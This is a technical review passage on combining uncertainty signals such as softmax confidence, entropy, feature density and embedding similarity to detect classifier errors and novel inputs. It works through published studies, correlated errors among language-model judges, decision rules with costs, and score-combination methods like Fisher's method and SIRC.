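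To measure how much this matters for detecting novel inputs, Pearce and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on each of five datasets in turn and treated the other four as novel. The average AUROC was 0.877 for base probability, 0.884 for entropy and 0.926 for a density score, which estimates how common vectors like the input's are in the training data. They attribute the gap between entropy and density to softmax, which can assign too much confidence to inputs far from the training data and assigns low confidence to some familiar inputs because the training classes overlap.

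They attribute the remaining 0.074, the gap between the density score's AUROC and a perfect one, to feature overlap, where familiar and novel inputs get the same vectors. If their density estimate is good, no score that uses only those vectors can close this gap. Overlap therefore caused more of the failure than softmax's treatment of inputs outside the training clusters did.

Pearce and colleagues observe that when base probability or entropy flags an input as novel, density usually does too, but not the other way round. If so, a composite of all three will catch few novel inputs that density alone would miss.

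Overlap almost vanished in networks pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. Average AUROC was 0.990 for base probability and 1.000 for density. But the five datasets included satellite images, pets and flowers, which have little in common, so this experiment mostly tested far-novel inputs.

### Why confidence often falls on novel inputs

Base probability's AUROC of 0.877 may seem surprising, because classifiers can be very confident on inputs far from their training data. Pearce and colleagues point to the fixed range of pixel values and to two properties of deep networks that reduce confidence on unfamiliar images.

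Two properties of the network help give unrelated images low confidence. The first is filtering. The network learns to extract features that separate its training classes, and an unrelated image usually has few of these features or has them in unusual combinations, so its feature vector is shorter or less closely aligned with any class. The second is the even spacing of the classes' weight vectors, which leaves a large low-confidence region between classes where such images can fall.

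A simplified formula from the same paper shows how these properties work together. If r is the length of the input's vector and c is its cosine with the best-matching class, then

confidence = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) e^(−r(c + 1/(K − 1)))).

With ten classes, a length r of 10 and a cosine c of 0.9, confidence is 0.9996. Halving the length to 5 lowers confidence to 0.95. Also reducing the cosine to 0.4 lowers it to 0.59.

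To test the role of spacing, the researchers fixed the weight vectors in various arrangements and trained the rest of a small network to recognise three handwritten digits. Every arrangement reached about 99.5 per cent accuracy, but only evenly spaced weights and freely learned weights gave a high AUROC for separating digits from pictures of clothing. To test filtering, they gave a digit classifier about 100 million random black-and-white patterns. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence were noisy but had digit-like features.

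These results weaken both the case for an outside score and the case against it. They suggest that, on common image tests, base probability already contains a fair amount of information about whether an input is novel, so another indicator has less to add. However, the results concern novel inputs and do not show that base probability reveals confident errors on familiar ones.

### Three meanings of independence

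People who call an indicator independent of a model may mean that its scores are statistically unrelated to the model's, that it misses different errors from the model, or that it comes from a source the model cannot influence. None of these guarantees the others.

It is easy to check whether a score is unrelated to base probability, but finding that it is doesn't show much. A random number is also unrelated to base probability, and it is useless for predicting errors. In the cell-line study by Mikkonen and colleagues, distance did not track the classifier's uncertainty, but it also did not track the errors of hierarchical classifiers in their breast-cancer check. Conversely, two scores can be correlated and still miss different errors. For example, both might fall on blurred photographs, while only one falls on mislabelled dogs and only the other on mislabelled birds.

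Whether the signals miss the same errors matters more. If two signals each miss 20 of a model's 100 errors, the number missed by both is 4 if the misses are independent, 12 if they have a correlation of 0.5, and 20 if they coincide completely.

Flagging an answer whenever either signal marks it as uncertain catches more errors, but it also produces more false alarms. Suppose the model also gives 900 right answers and each signal wrongly flags 90 of them. If the false alarms are independent, the two signals together flag 171 right answers. A fair comparison would therefore lower the threshold for one signal until it flags as many answers as the pair does, and then compare how many errors each method catches.

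The design of the system determines whether a source is beyond the model's influence, as a separate encoder is. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, distinguishes several kinds of independence for language models that review other models' work. A reviewer has context independence if it cannot see the conversation that produced the text, temporal independence if it has no memory of an earlier review, and structural independence if it isn't subordinate to the writer. It has model independence if it is a different model, though Song notes that this does not guarantee different training data or uncorrelated errors.

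Outside sources can be wrong on the same cases simply because those cases are hard. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates by small language models. Repeated answers to each question varied independently around their average. But the errors of single answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59, partly because the models tended to overestimate or underestimate on the same questions.

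### Testing for added information

An indicator adds information only if it improves the prediction of errors once the model's own confidence is known. Suppose 1,000 answers all have a base probability near 0.9, and 100 of them are wrong. The answers are split by embedding similarity into two halves of 500. If each half contains 50 errors, similarity adds nothing at this level of confidence. If the less similar half contains 80 errors and the other 20, the error rates are 16 and 4 per cent, and similarity adds information beyond base probability.

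Pooling answers from all confidence levels can make embedding similarity look more informative than it is. Answers with low similarity may be wrong more often only because they also have low base probability, and in that case the user could have found the same errors without the encoder.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they ask whether a new blood marker adds to what doctors already know. Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, recommend testing the marker in a regression that includes the existing predictors. For a composite score, the regression would be

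ln(q/(1 − q)) = a + b × (model's own confidence) + c × (new indicator),

where q is the probability that the answer is wrong. If c is zero, the new indicator adds nothing to this equation.

A non-zero c can still be misleading if base probability enters the regression on the wrong scale. With two classes, base probability fully determines entropy, but entropy might still have a non-zero coefficient because it corrects for a curve that a straight line can't fit. Comparing answers within narrow bands of base probability, as in the example above, largely avoids this problem, as does replacing the straight line for base probability with a flexible curve.

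Vickers and colleagues advise against the common alternative, a significance test on the difference in AUROC with and without the new marker. In their simulations, the AUROC test often failed to detect useful markers. In one setting with 500 patients, it detected a useful marker in about 10 per cent of trials, compared with about 60 per cent for the regression test. Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013) reply in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* that these simulations misused the AUROC test. The dispute is about statistical significance, and Vickers and colleagues still recommend AUROC for describing the size of an improvement if researchers measure it on new data or by cross-validation.

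The size of the improvement matters because a real effect may be too small to change any decision. *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026) tested an entropy calculated over the candidate answers that a language model produces in one decoding run. Adding it to three other signals from the same run improved the prediction of correct answers in all eight settings, but by only 0.001 to 0.023 in AUROC. Signals from a single model can therefore add to one another, though the gain may be slight. (A small gain is also what one would expect when the existing signals already predict well.)

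### Whether a second model is independent

Another model is an outside source, but it may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied the answers of 349 language models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, it measured how often they chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

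On Helm, pairs of models gave the same answer to an average of 60 per cent of the questions both got wrong, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, they agreed on 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and, where they knew it, architecture. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.9 per cent of the questions both got wrong.

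Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. The agreement rate also doesn't measure how often the second model is wrong when the first one is. Suppose one model makes 100 errors and a second model is wrong on 40 of the same questions. If they agree on 60 per cent of those 40, the second model repeats 24 of the 100 errors and disagrees with the other 76. Those disagreements are still a useful warning, although the second model would repeat only about 13 errors if the wrong answers were chosen at random.

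Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies, were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an effective number of independent judges, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For these three judges, it is 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the same formula to nine models from seven families that judged how one sentence relates to another, and found 2.2 effective judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared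 with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91 per cent of the time.

Errors were much less correlated between frontier models and small open-weight models, with a correlation of 0.07 in the study by Hossain and colleagues. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. On one dataset, adding five of them to six frontier models raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed group's majority vote was still less accurate than that of the three frontier models from different companies, at 91.5 per cent against 93.3 per cent. An indicator's errors can therefore differ from the model's simply because the indicator is wrong more often.

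Song's experiment gives more support for using a second model. Reviewers looked for 150 errors planted in code and documents. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 43 per cent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 57 per cent. However, this combination did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may reflect that model's ability as much as its independence.

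These studies all compare models that give answers. A separate encoder supplies only vectors, so the correlations the studies found do not apply directly to embedding similarity. Research cited by Kim and colleagues shows that embeddings from one model can be translated into those of another, which gives some reason to expect overlap.

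## The view that errors and novelty need separate signals

Averaging embedding similarity with the model's own confidence can hide any information the similarity adds. Some researchers want a system to estimate the chance of error and the novelty of the input separately, both to avoid this and because the two problems call for different responses. A doctor may order another test when a scan of a familiar kind could show either of two diseases, but if the scan comes from a new type of machine, the hospital may first have to find out whether the model works on such scans.

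Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, distinguish ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. In ambiguity rejection, the system abstains on inputs close to the boundary between classes, while in novelty rejection it abstains on inputs far from the training data, such as patients younger than those it was trained on. The distinction follows an older one between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or overlap in the data, so collecting more examples of the same kind doesn't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more examples can reduce it.

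### Why entropy mixes ambiguity with novelty

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) argue that entropy cannot reliably separate ambiguous inputs from novel ones. They trained networks on Dirty-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that includes many with more than one plausible label, and then tested them on pictures of clothing. Entropy was low for clear digits and high for ambiguous ones, but it could take any value for clothing, so high entropy might mean either an ambiguous digit or a picture of clothing.

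Their explanation starts from an ensemble, a group of networks that learn from the same data but begin with different random weights. The uncertainty of the group splits into two parts:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement among the members.

Suppose an ensemble of networks sorts inputs into two classes. On an ambiguous input, every member gives each class 0.5. On a novel input, half the members give the first class 0.99 and the other half give the second class 0.99. The average prediction is 0.5 for each class on both inputs, so its entropy is 0.693 nats both times. Each member's own entropy is also 0.693 on the ambiguous input, but it is only 0.056 on the novel one, where disagreement between members accounts for the other 0.637. A single network from the ensemble would therefore have lower entropy on the novel input than on the ambiguous one.

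Mukhoti and colleagues prove more generally that if two inputs have the same ensemble entropy but the members disagree more about one of them, at least one member has lower entropy on that input than on the other. When ensemble entropy is fixed, more disagreement means lower average entropy across the members, so at least one member's entropy must be lower.

Nguyen, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Out of Distribution Data Detection Using Dropout Bayesian Neural Networks*, cite this as proof that one cannot infer epistemic uncertainty from softmax entropy. Their claim is stronger than the theorem, which shows only that some networks put some pairs of inputs in the wrong order. In Pearce and colleagues' tests, entropy still detected novel images fairly well. Entropy is better described as an unreliable sign of novelty, especially where many familiar inputs are ambiguous. Standard image collections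 contain few such inputs, so tests on them often don't reveal the problem.

Mukhoti and colleagues propose Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), which uses a density score alongside entropy. After training, DDU fits one Gaussian per class to the feature vectors of the training examples and sums the Gaussians, weighted by class frequency. The score is the value of this sum at a new input's feature vector. If it is low, the user should not trust the prediction, whatever its entropy. Entropy indicates whether a high-density input is clear or ambiguous. Density can't replace entropy for this purpose, because clear and ambiguous digits had overlapping densities.

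The softmax is still useful even though the fitted Gaussians also imply a probability for each class, because the parameters that best describe where the data lie are not generally those that best predict the labels. In an artificial example with three classes and 4 per cent wrong labels, Gaussians fitted this way assigned no aleatoric uncertainty to an ambiguous point.

The difference matters when people use uncertainty to decide which examples to label next. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled digits and repeatedly added five from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every ordinary one. Choosing by density gave 70 per cent accuracy with 240 labelled examples, whereas choosing by entropy never gave much more than 50 per cent. Entropy doesn't separate ambiguous digits from digits that are new to the network, and labels for ambiguous digits teach the network little.

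A second signal is useful only if the network gives novel inputs distinctive vectors. With two older network designs, the densities of clothing images and digit images overlapped. DDU separated them better in a network whose training limited how much each layer could stretch distances.

Nguyen and colleagues found another way a second signal can fail. They ran a digit classifier repeatedly with random units switched off and measured how widely its feature vectors spread. When they measured spread by Euclidean distance, it mostly tracked the length of the vectors. This relationship was nearly the same for digits and novel images, so the spread added little information beyond the length itself. Cosine distance, which ignores length, separated the two groups better.

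### Splitting uncertainty among neighbours

DDU's entropy and density have different units, so they can't be added directly. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues, 2022) puts both kinds of uncertainty on the scale of error probability. Its method, NUQ, finds the training examples nearest to an input in the network's feature space and gives closer ones more weight. With two classes, NUQ estimates the probability of one class as η, the weighted share of neighbours in that class.

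The chance of error then has two sources. Even the best possible classifier would be wrong with probability min(η, 1 − η), because the classes overlap. A real classifier makes further errors because it has to estimate η from limited data. If τ is the typical size of the estimation error, a standard approximation gives

τ² = C × η(1 − η) / (N × p),

where N is the number of training examples, p is their density around the input, and C is a constant that depends on how the method weights neighbours. NUQ uses

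total uncertainty = min(η, 1 − η) + 1.6τ,

where 1.6 is a rounded value of 2√(2/π). The terms measure ambiguity and lack of data.

Suppose C/(N × p) is 0.001 where training examples are dense and 0.1 where they are a hundred times sparser. An input in the dense region with η = 0.60 has a total uncertainty of 0.40 + 0.02 = 0.42. An input in the sparse region with η = 0.95 has a total of 0.05 + 0.11 = 0.16. The second total is lower, but about two-thirds of it comes from lack of data. Kotelevskii and colleagues use the total to decide when to abstain and the lack-of-data term alone to detect novel inputs.

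They also tested whether DDU's density could identify which answers a text classifier should withhold. When they trained the classifier on small samples, density sometimes did worse than base probability. They suggest this happened because the training vectors did not fit DDU's Gaussian distributions.

NUQ assumes that the relationship between inputs and labels is the same in training and in use. This is reasonable for part-of-speech labels in tweets, but not for a bird classifier given a new species.

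The two terms are also not fully separate, because η(1 − η) appears in the lack-of-data term. The published algorithm uses only a fixed number of nearest neighbours. If they all have the same label, the estimate of η(1 − η) is zero, and so is the lack-of-data term, however far away the neighbours are. Unless the program sets a minimum value, NUQ could therefore give zero uncertainty for some very distant inputs.

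### From Chow's rule to a rule for novel inputs

A system with separate signals for errors and novelty must still use them to decide whether to answer. If every input is familiar, Chow's rule is enough. With a loss of 1 for each error, the system should abstain when r, its probability of error on the input, exceeds the loss for abstaining. If the model's probabilities are the true ones, r is 1 minus the base probability.

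Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, extend the rule to a stream of inputs in which a share π is novel. Their rule needs three costs:

- the cost of rejecting a familiar input, c₁
- the cost of answering a novel input, c₂
- the cost of rejecting a novel input, c₃, which is lower than c₂.

It also needs a density ratio, g, which is how common inputs like this one are among novel inputs, divided by how common they are among familiar ones. The odds that an input is novel are then g × π/(1 − π). Rejecting is cheaper than answering when

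r + odds × c₂ > c₁ + odds × c₃.

Rearranging gives the optimal rule, which is to reject when

r + w × g > c₁, where w = (c₂ − c₃) × π/(1 − π).

When there are no novel inputs, π is zero and the rule reduces to Chow's rule. The table applies the rule to two new inputs, with a weight w of 0.1, a threshold c₁ of 0.35, and r equal to 1 minus the base probability.

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
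| Base probability | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Error probability if familiar, r | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Novel-to-familiar density ratio, g | 0.1 | 5 |
| Score, r + 0.1 × g | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Decision with the full rule | Reject | Reject |
| Decision with the model's own confidence alone | Reject | Accept |

A weight of 0.1 would be right if one input in eleven were novel, answering a novel input carried the same loss as an error, and rejecting one carried no loss. The odds that B is novel would then be 0.5, so B would be twice as likely to be familiar as novel. Rejecting it would still have the lower average loss, at 2/3 × 0.35, or 0.233, compared with (2/3 × 0.03) + (1/3 × 1), or 0.353, for answering.

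Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) derive the same form of rule in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* and show that base probability alone can fail at any threshold. Suppose a classifier is trained on three bird species but may be shown a fourth, unknown one. One photograph has true probabilities of 0.30 for each known species and 0.10 for the unknown one. Another has 0.10 for each known species and 0.70 for the unknown one. A perfect classifier of the known species would give each of them one third in both cases, so neither base probability nor entropy could distinguish the photographs. If a third photograph had true probabilities of 0.29, 0.005 and 0.005 for the known species and 0.70 for the unknown one, the classifier would give the first species 0.97, even though the bird is probably from the unknown species.

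In a synthetic example, Franc and colleagues show the benefit of using both quantities. They required each method to accept at least 70 per cent of familiar inputs and at most 20 per cent of novel ones. A method that could adjust the relative weight of two scores had an error rate of 13.3 per cent on the familiar inputs it accepted. Two methods with a single fixed score had error rates of 14.3 and 15.7 per cent, and a third could not meet the requirements. These results show that the theory works when the scores are suitable, but real scores may be much worse.

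### One score for one set of costs

The theory partly supports composite scores, since the best decision comes from a single number. But that number is right only for particular costs and a particular share of novel inputs. With the costs in the example, the rule rejects B only if more than about 6 per cent of inputs are novel. If the share falls to 1 per cent, the weight falls to about 0.01. A still scores 0.40, but B scores only 0.08, so the system should answer B. The change also reverses the ranking of A and B, so adjusting the threshold can't compensate for the wrong weight.

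A fixed penalty for answering a novel input is also a simplification, because the penalty should be smaller for labelling a novel tweet than for naming a bird of an unknown species. A system that receives both kinds of input might need a separate weight for each.

Users who don't know π, the share of novel inputs, can instead set a minimum share of familiar inputs that the system must accept. Within that limit, *SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) minimises a weighted sum of the error rate on accepted familiar inputs and the share of novel inputs accepted. The user also has to choose the weights. The best score is again r plus a multiple of g. If the system must accept 90 per cent of familiar inputs and the weights are equal, the multiple is 0.9.

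The harder problem is to estimate g. The same paper proves that no method that learns only from familiar data can guarantee a nearly optimal rule for every possible distribution. Two systems might have identical training data but encounter different novel inputs, and so need different rules. A low density of familiar data is a good substitute for a high ratio only under some assumption about the novel inputs, for example that they are spread evenly through the feature space. Franc and colleagues instead train a model to distinguish training inputs from an unlabelled sample of inputs recorded in use, and derive the ratio from its output.

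Embedding similarity does not give this ratio directly, because its scale depends on the encoder. A plain average of base probability, normalised entropy and similarity has the same general form as the optimal rule, but there is therefore no reason to expect its weights to be right.

### A safety score that measured only one signal

*AISA* (Smetana, Neece and Khazanovich, 2026), which presents a framework for highway construction safety, gives a practical example of what can happen when a score leaves out novelty. The system turns an accident report into a vector, and small neural networks assign codes for the event, the source and nature of the injury, and the body part affected. The researchers wanted one score for the quality of a report, but they point out that such a score mixes informativeness (whether the text contains enough detail), familiarity (whether it resembles the training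 reports) and determinacy (whether the networks settle on one code).

Their final score nevertheless averages only determinacy, which they calculate as normalised-entropy confidence. If a network chooses the code for "nonclassifiable", they count its determinacy as zero. The researchers trained the networks on severe-injury reports and compared 15,439 test reports from the same database with 1,197 death reports from another database.

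| | Injury reports | Fatality reports |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.812 | 0.811 |
| Share scoring 0.90 or more | 20% | 42% |
| Mean determinacy, event | 0.816 | 0.976 |
| Mean determinacy, source | 0.778 | 0.987 |
| Mean determinacy, nature | 0.851 | 0.456 |
| Mean determinacy, part of body | 0.802 | 0.824 |

The mean score hardly changed, because much higher determinacy for event and source offset the zeros for nature. But the event network matched the database codes for 75 per cent of the injury reports and only 54 per cent of the labels that one of the researchers gave to a sample of 100 fatality reports. Different people assigned the two sets of labels, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they are no evidence that the higher determinacy reflected better answers.

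Smetana and colleagues conclude that the score mainly measures softmax saturation, meaning how close the networks' top probabilities are to 1. They recommend showing users the three most likely codes for each field and letting them choose. AISA has no measure of familiarity, so it does not test a full composite score. The system already computes embeddings of the reports, so a similarity score would have been easy to add, though it is unknown how useful one would be for fatality reports.

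### When an operator needs one decision

Under the optimal rule, a program can estimate error and novelty separately and still produce one decision for each answer. This addresses much of the objection operators may reasonably raise, that they need a single decision and would have to combine the two numbers themselves.

Leaving the combination undefined can also mean that one signal goes unused. *probly* (2026), a software library for measuring uncertainty, reports DDU's density and entropy separately and has no default total. For selective prediction with DDU, it uses entropy alone, so the density has no effect on which answers the system accepts.

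Separate thresholds for the two signals, as in the successive checks of Li and colleagues, are simpler to explain than the optimal rule but can give different decisions. Suppose a system rejects an input if its error probability is above 0.35 or its density ratio is above 3.5. An input with an error probability of 0.25 and a ratio of 2 passes both checks. Under the optimal rule with a weight of 0.1 on the ratio, the input scores 0.25 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.45, and the system should reject it.

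However, the optimal rule's advantage depends on good estimates. If the true ratio for B were 0.1 and the program wrongly estimated it as 5, the system would reject an answer that was almost certainly right. When novelty estimates are poor, giving them little or no weight may work better.

A single score is enough to decide whether to accept or reject a case, but not to decide whether a rejected case should go to a specialist or to the team that maintains the model. The rule rejects both A and B, but error probability accounts for 0.40 of A's score of 0.41, while novelty accounts for 0.50 of B's 0.53. A specialist might be able to settle A, whereas B is a reason to check whether the model has started receiving a new kind of input. If it has, the operator can recalculate the scores with a larger weight, provided the system stored both parts.

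## How the indicators are combined into one score

The same indicator values can lead to different decisions depending on the rule that combines them. Researchers disagree about how much data a good rule needs. A fixed formula needs none, so anyone can apply it to a new model immediately, but its weights and scales are guesses. Supporters of trained combiners argue that people can learn how much each indicator should count only from answers graded as right or wrong. Some rules need a sample of familiar inputs but no graded answers.

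Training a combiner is easier to justify for detecting errors than for detecting novel inputs, because a team can usually grade some answers to familiar inputs but seldom knows what novel inputs will look like. *Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) names this lack of representative data as an obstacle to training a combiner to detect novelty.

### One case under six rules

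Suppose a classifier assigns four classes the probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The base probability, p, is 0.97 and the normalised-entropy confidence, h, is 0.88. The input's similarity to the nearest training examples, s, is 0.30. Familiar inputs have a mean similarity of 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.15, so only about 1 per cent of them have a similarity of 0.30 or less. The system accepts any answer with a combined score of at least 0.70.

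A **weighted average** gives the score w₁p + w₂h + w₃s, with weights that sum to 1. With equal weights, the score is 0.72, so the system accepts the answer. This rule assumes that the indicators share a scale and that a high value on one can make up for a low value on another. The second assumption fails here because the low similarity was the only sign of a problem, and the two high values outweighed it. The system would reject the answer only if s fell below 0.25.

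Including both probability and entropy also counts one source twice, since h can only be between 0.88 and 0.90 when p is 0.97. If the designer averages p and h first and gives the pair half the weight, the score falls to 0.61 and the system rejects the answer. Franc and colleagues' optimal rule is also a weighted sum, but its novelty term has no upper limit, so extreme novelty can outweigh any level of confidence.

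The **minimum** rule takes the smallest of p, h and s as the score, which here is 0.30. Any single indicator can block an answer, so this rule suits a system where each low value is a real warning. It typically fails when the indicators have different scales. At a threshold of 0.70, similarity alone would block about 63 per cent of familiar inputs, since their average similarity is 0.65. Similarity would also be the smallest of the three for most inputs, so the score for those inputs would not depend on the model's confidence. A threshold of 0.40 would block far fewer familiar inputs and still reject this answer.

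**Product.** The score is p × h × s, or 0.26. A comparable threshold is 0.34, the product of three values of 0.70, so the system rejects the answer. Multiplication makes sense when the factors are probabilities of independent conditions that must all hold. Here, p and h describe the same condition, and s is a cosine similarity, not a probability.

A product also depends on where each scale starts. For this input, p × s is 0.29. For another input with p = 0.60 and s = 0.50, it is 0.30, so the second input ranks slightly higher. If the program first rescales cosine similarity to run from 0 to 1, the similarities become 0.65 and 0.75 and the products become 0.63 and 0.45, so the first input ranks much higher.

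**Sum of ranks.** A program can avoid the problem of scale by replacing each indicator with its percentile among held-out familiar inputs, which need no labels. If a base probability of 0.97 and an entropy confidence of 0.88 are both at the 60th percentile, and the embedding similarity is at the 1st, the mean percentile is 0.40. Ranking inputs by this mean gives the same order as ranking them by the sum. A threshold that accepts 95 per cent of familiar inputs would lie between about 0.15 and 0.22, depending on how closely base probability and entropy confidence agree, so the system accepts the answer.

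This rule treats percentiles as evenly spaced, which hides extreme values. An input at the 40th percentile on every indicator also scores 0.40, though nothing about it is unusual. If an input's similarity is lower than that of every familiar input in the sample, its similarity percentile is 0, however strange the input is.

**Combined p-values.** The same percentiles can serve as p-values, where a p-value is the chance that a familiar input would score at least as low. Fisher's method adds their logarithms:

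X = −2 (ln r₁ + ln r₂ + … + ln r_k),

where r₁ to r_k are the p-values. Very small p-values now count for much more than middling ones, because ln 0.01 is −4.6 while ln 0.60 is only −0.5. If the p-values are independent and evenly spread for familiar inputs, X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. *CODiT* (2022), which uses the method to detect novel time series, turns X into a single p-value. For three indicators the formula is

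combined p-value = t (1 + L + L²/2),

where t is the product of the three p-values and L is −ln t. Here t is 0.0036 and the combined p-value is 0.08, so a system that rejects inputs below 0.05 accepts this one. If the designer leaves entropy out, the formula for two indicators is t (1 + L), with t = 0.006. The combined p-value is then 0.04 and the system rejects the answer. The second vote from the model's output was enough to reverse the decision.

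The independence assumption is wrong whenever p and h are both included. Brown's correction, which Dadalto and colleagues use, adjusts the chi-squared distribution to the actual variance of X. In the extreme case where p and h always have the same p-value, the combined p-value rises from 0.08 to 0.12, because large values of X are then more common among familiar inputs. As Dadalto and colleagues note, the correction never changes the order of the inputs. It gives the threshold the right false-alarm rate, but entropy still has extra weight in the score. The designer can remove that extra weight only by dropping one of the two indicators or merging them.

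An alternative is to use the smallest p-value. With three independent indicators, the chance that at least one p-value is 0.01 or lower is about 3 per cent, so a 5 per cent threshold rejects an answer whose smallest p-value is 0.01. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) recommends this rule for combining several encoders when each detects a different kind of novelty well.

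**Trained combiner.** Logistic regression estimates the weights from graded answers:

ln(q/(1 − q)) = a + b₁p + b₂h + b₃s,

where q is the chance that the answer is right. It assumes that the log-odds change in a straight line with each indicator and that future inputs will resemble the graded ones. Suppose a combiner without entropy learns from familiar inputs, where similarity had little to do with errors, and arrives at −2.5 + 5p + 0.5s. It gives the answer a 92 per cent chance of being right. Another combiner learns from a mixture that includes novel inputs, all of them marked wrong, and arrives at −4.5 + 4p + 4s. It gives the same answer 64 per cent.

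The weights can also be hard to interpret. *ShiftGuard* (2026) trained logistic regressions to predict an image classifier's errors, first from base probability and entropy, then with a feature distance added. The coefficient on base probability was positive, so with the other signals held fixed, higher confidence meant a higher predicted chance of error. *ShiftGuard* warns against reading this as the general relationship between confidence and errors. When two indicators are nearly the same, a regression can give one a large weight that is offset by the weight on the other.

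| Rule | Data needed | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | None | 0.72 | Accept (threshold 0.70) |
| Average, p and h sharing half the weight | None | 0.61 | Reject (0.70) |
| Minimum | None | 0.30 | Reject (0.40) |
| Product | None | 0.26 | Reject (0.34) |
| Mean percentile | Familiar inputs, no labels | 0.40 | Accept (0.22) |
| Fisher's method, three indicators | Familiar inputs, no labels | 0.08 | Accept (0.05) |
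| Fisher's method without entropy | Familiar inputs, no labels | 0.04 | Reject (0.05) |
| Logistic regression, familiar inputs | Graded answers | 0.92 | Accept (0.70) |
| Logistic regression, familiar and novel inputs | Graded answers and novel examples | 0.64 | Reject (0.70) |

The invented case shows how the rules differ, but it can't show which is best, since the answer might be right.

### Fisher's method with fourteen detectors

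Dadalto and colleagues tested several of these rules on a ResNet-50 image classifier trained on ImageNet. They combined fourteen novelty scores, including base probability, Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance, and tested the combinations on eight collections of novel images. Fisher's method had an average AUROC of 0.898 across the collections, compared with 0.893 for the mean percentile and 0.885 for the smallest p-value.

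The best single score averaged 0.884, against 0.835 for base probability, so someone who already knew which score to pick could get most of the improvement without combining any scores. A plain average of the fourteen scores, after rescaling each to the same mean and spread, reached 0.893, so Fisher's formula added only half a point over the plain average.

Combining the scores was more useful as protection against choosing a bad individual score. Nearest-neighbour distance, for example, had an AUROC of 0.976 on pictures of textures but 0.643 on the classes most closely related to the familiar ones. Combining the scores with Fisher's method beat every individual score on four of the eight collections and ranked fourth or better on the others. However, these tests all measured how well the scores detect unfamiliar inputs, so they don't show whether the combined score separates right answers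 from wrong ones.

Fourteen scores from one classifier are also far from independent. *CORE* (2026) makes the same criticism of two earlier detectors. NNGuide multiplies a logit-based score by nearest-neighbour similarity, and ComboOOD adds Mahalanobis distance to nearest-neighbour distance. In each detector, the two parts come from the same feature vector, so a fault in the features can weaken both at once.

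### SIRC and the cost of improving novelty detection

A rule that improves novelty detection can make error detection worse. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) explains that novelty detection improves when familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong receive higher scores, because those inputs are still familiar. But a system meant to act only on correct answers needs low scores for both errors and novel inputs.

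A weighted sum forces a compromise between the two aims. Features that say little about errors can still help to detect novel inputs, but any weight on them blurs the distinction that softmax draws between right and wrong answers. Xia and Bouganis designed Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC) to limit this loss. With base probability as the main score and f as a feature score that is lower for novel inputs, the formula is

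score = −(1 − p) × (1 + e^(−b(f − a))).

The first factor is the model's uncertainty and the second is a penalty for unusual features. By default, a is three standard deviations below the mean of f on familiar inputs, and b is 1 divided by the standard deviation. The penalty is 1.05 at the mean, 2 at three standard deviations below it, and 8.4 at five.

Suppose the system accepts an answer if its uncertainty times the penalty is at most 0.30. The base probability must then be at least 0.70 with a penalty of 1, 0.85 with a penalty of 2, and 0.96 with a penalty of 8.4. An answer with a base probability below 0.70 fails regardless of its features, so the feature score affects the decision only when softmax confidence is already high.

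If similarity is the feature score, the penalty in the four-class case is 1.5, which raises uncertainty from 0.03 to 0.045. The system still accepts the answer, because SIRC gives little weight to a similarity that one in a hundred familiar inputs would have. At a base probability of 0.9999, the system would reject the answer only if the feature score were about 11 standard deviations below the mean. This is a limitation for inputs far from the training data, where Hein and colleagues showed that softmax confidence can approach 1.

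SIRC is based on the assumption that the feature score can't be used to separate right answers from wrong ones but adds information to softmax for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Xia and Bouganis used two such scores, neither of which is an embedding similarity. One is the sum of the absolute values in the feature vector. The other is the residual, which measures how much of the vector lies outside the main directions of variation in the familiar data. Setting a and b requires familiar inputs but no labels, and the classifier's own training set is sufficient.

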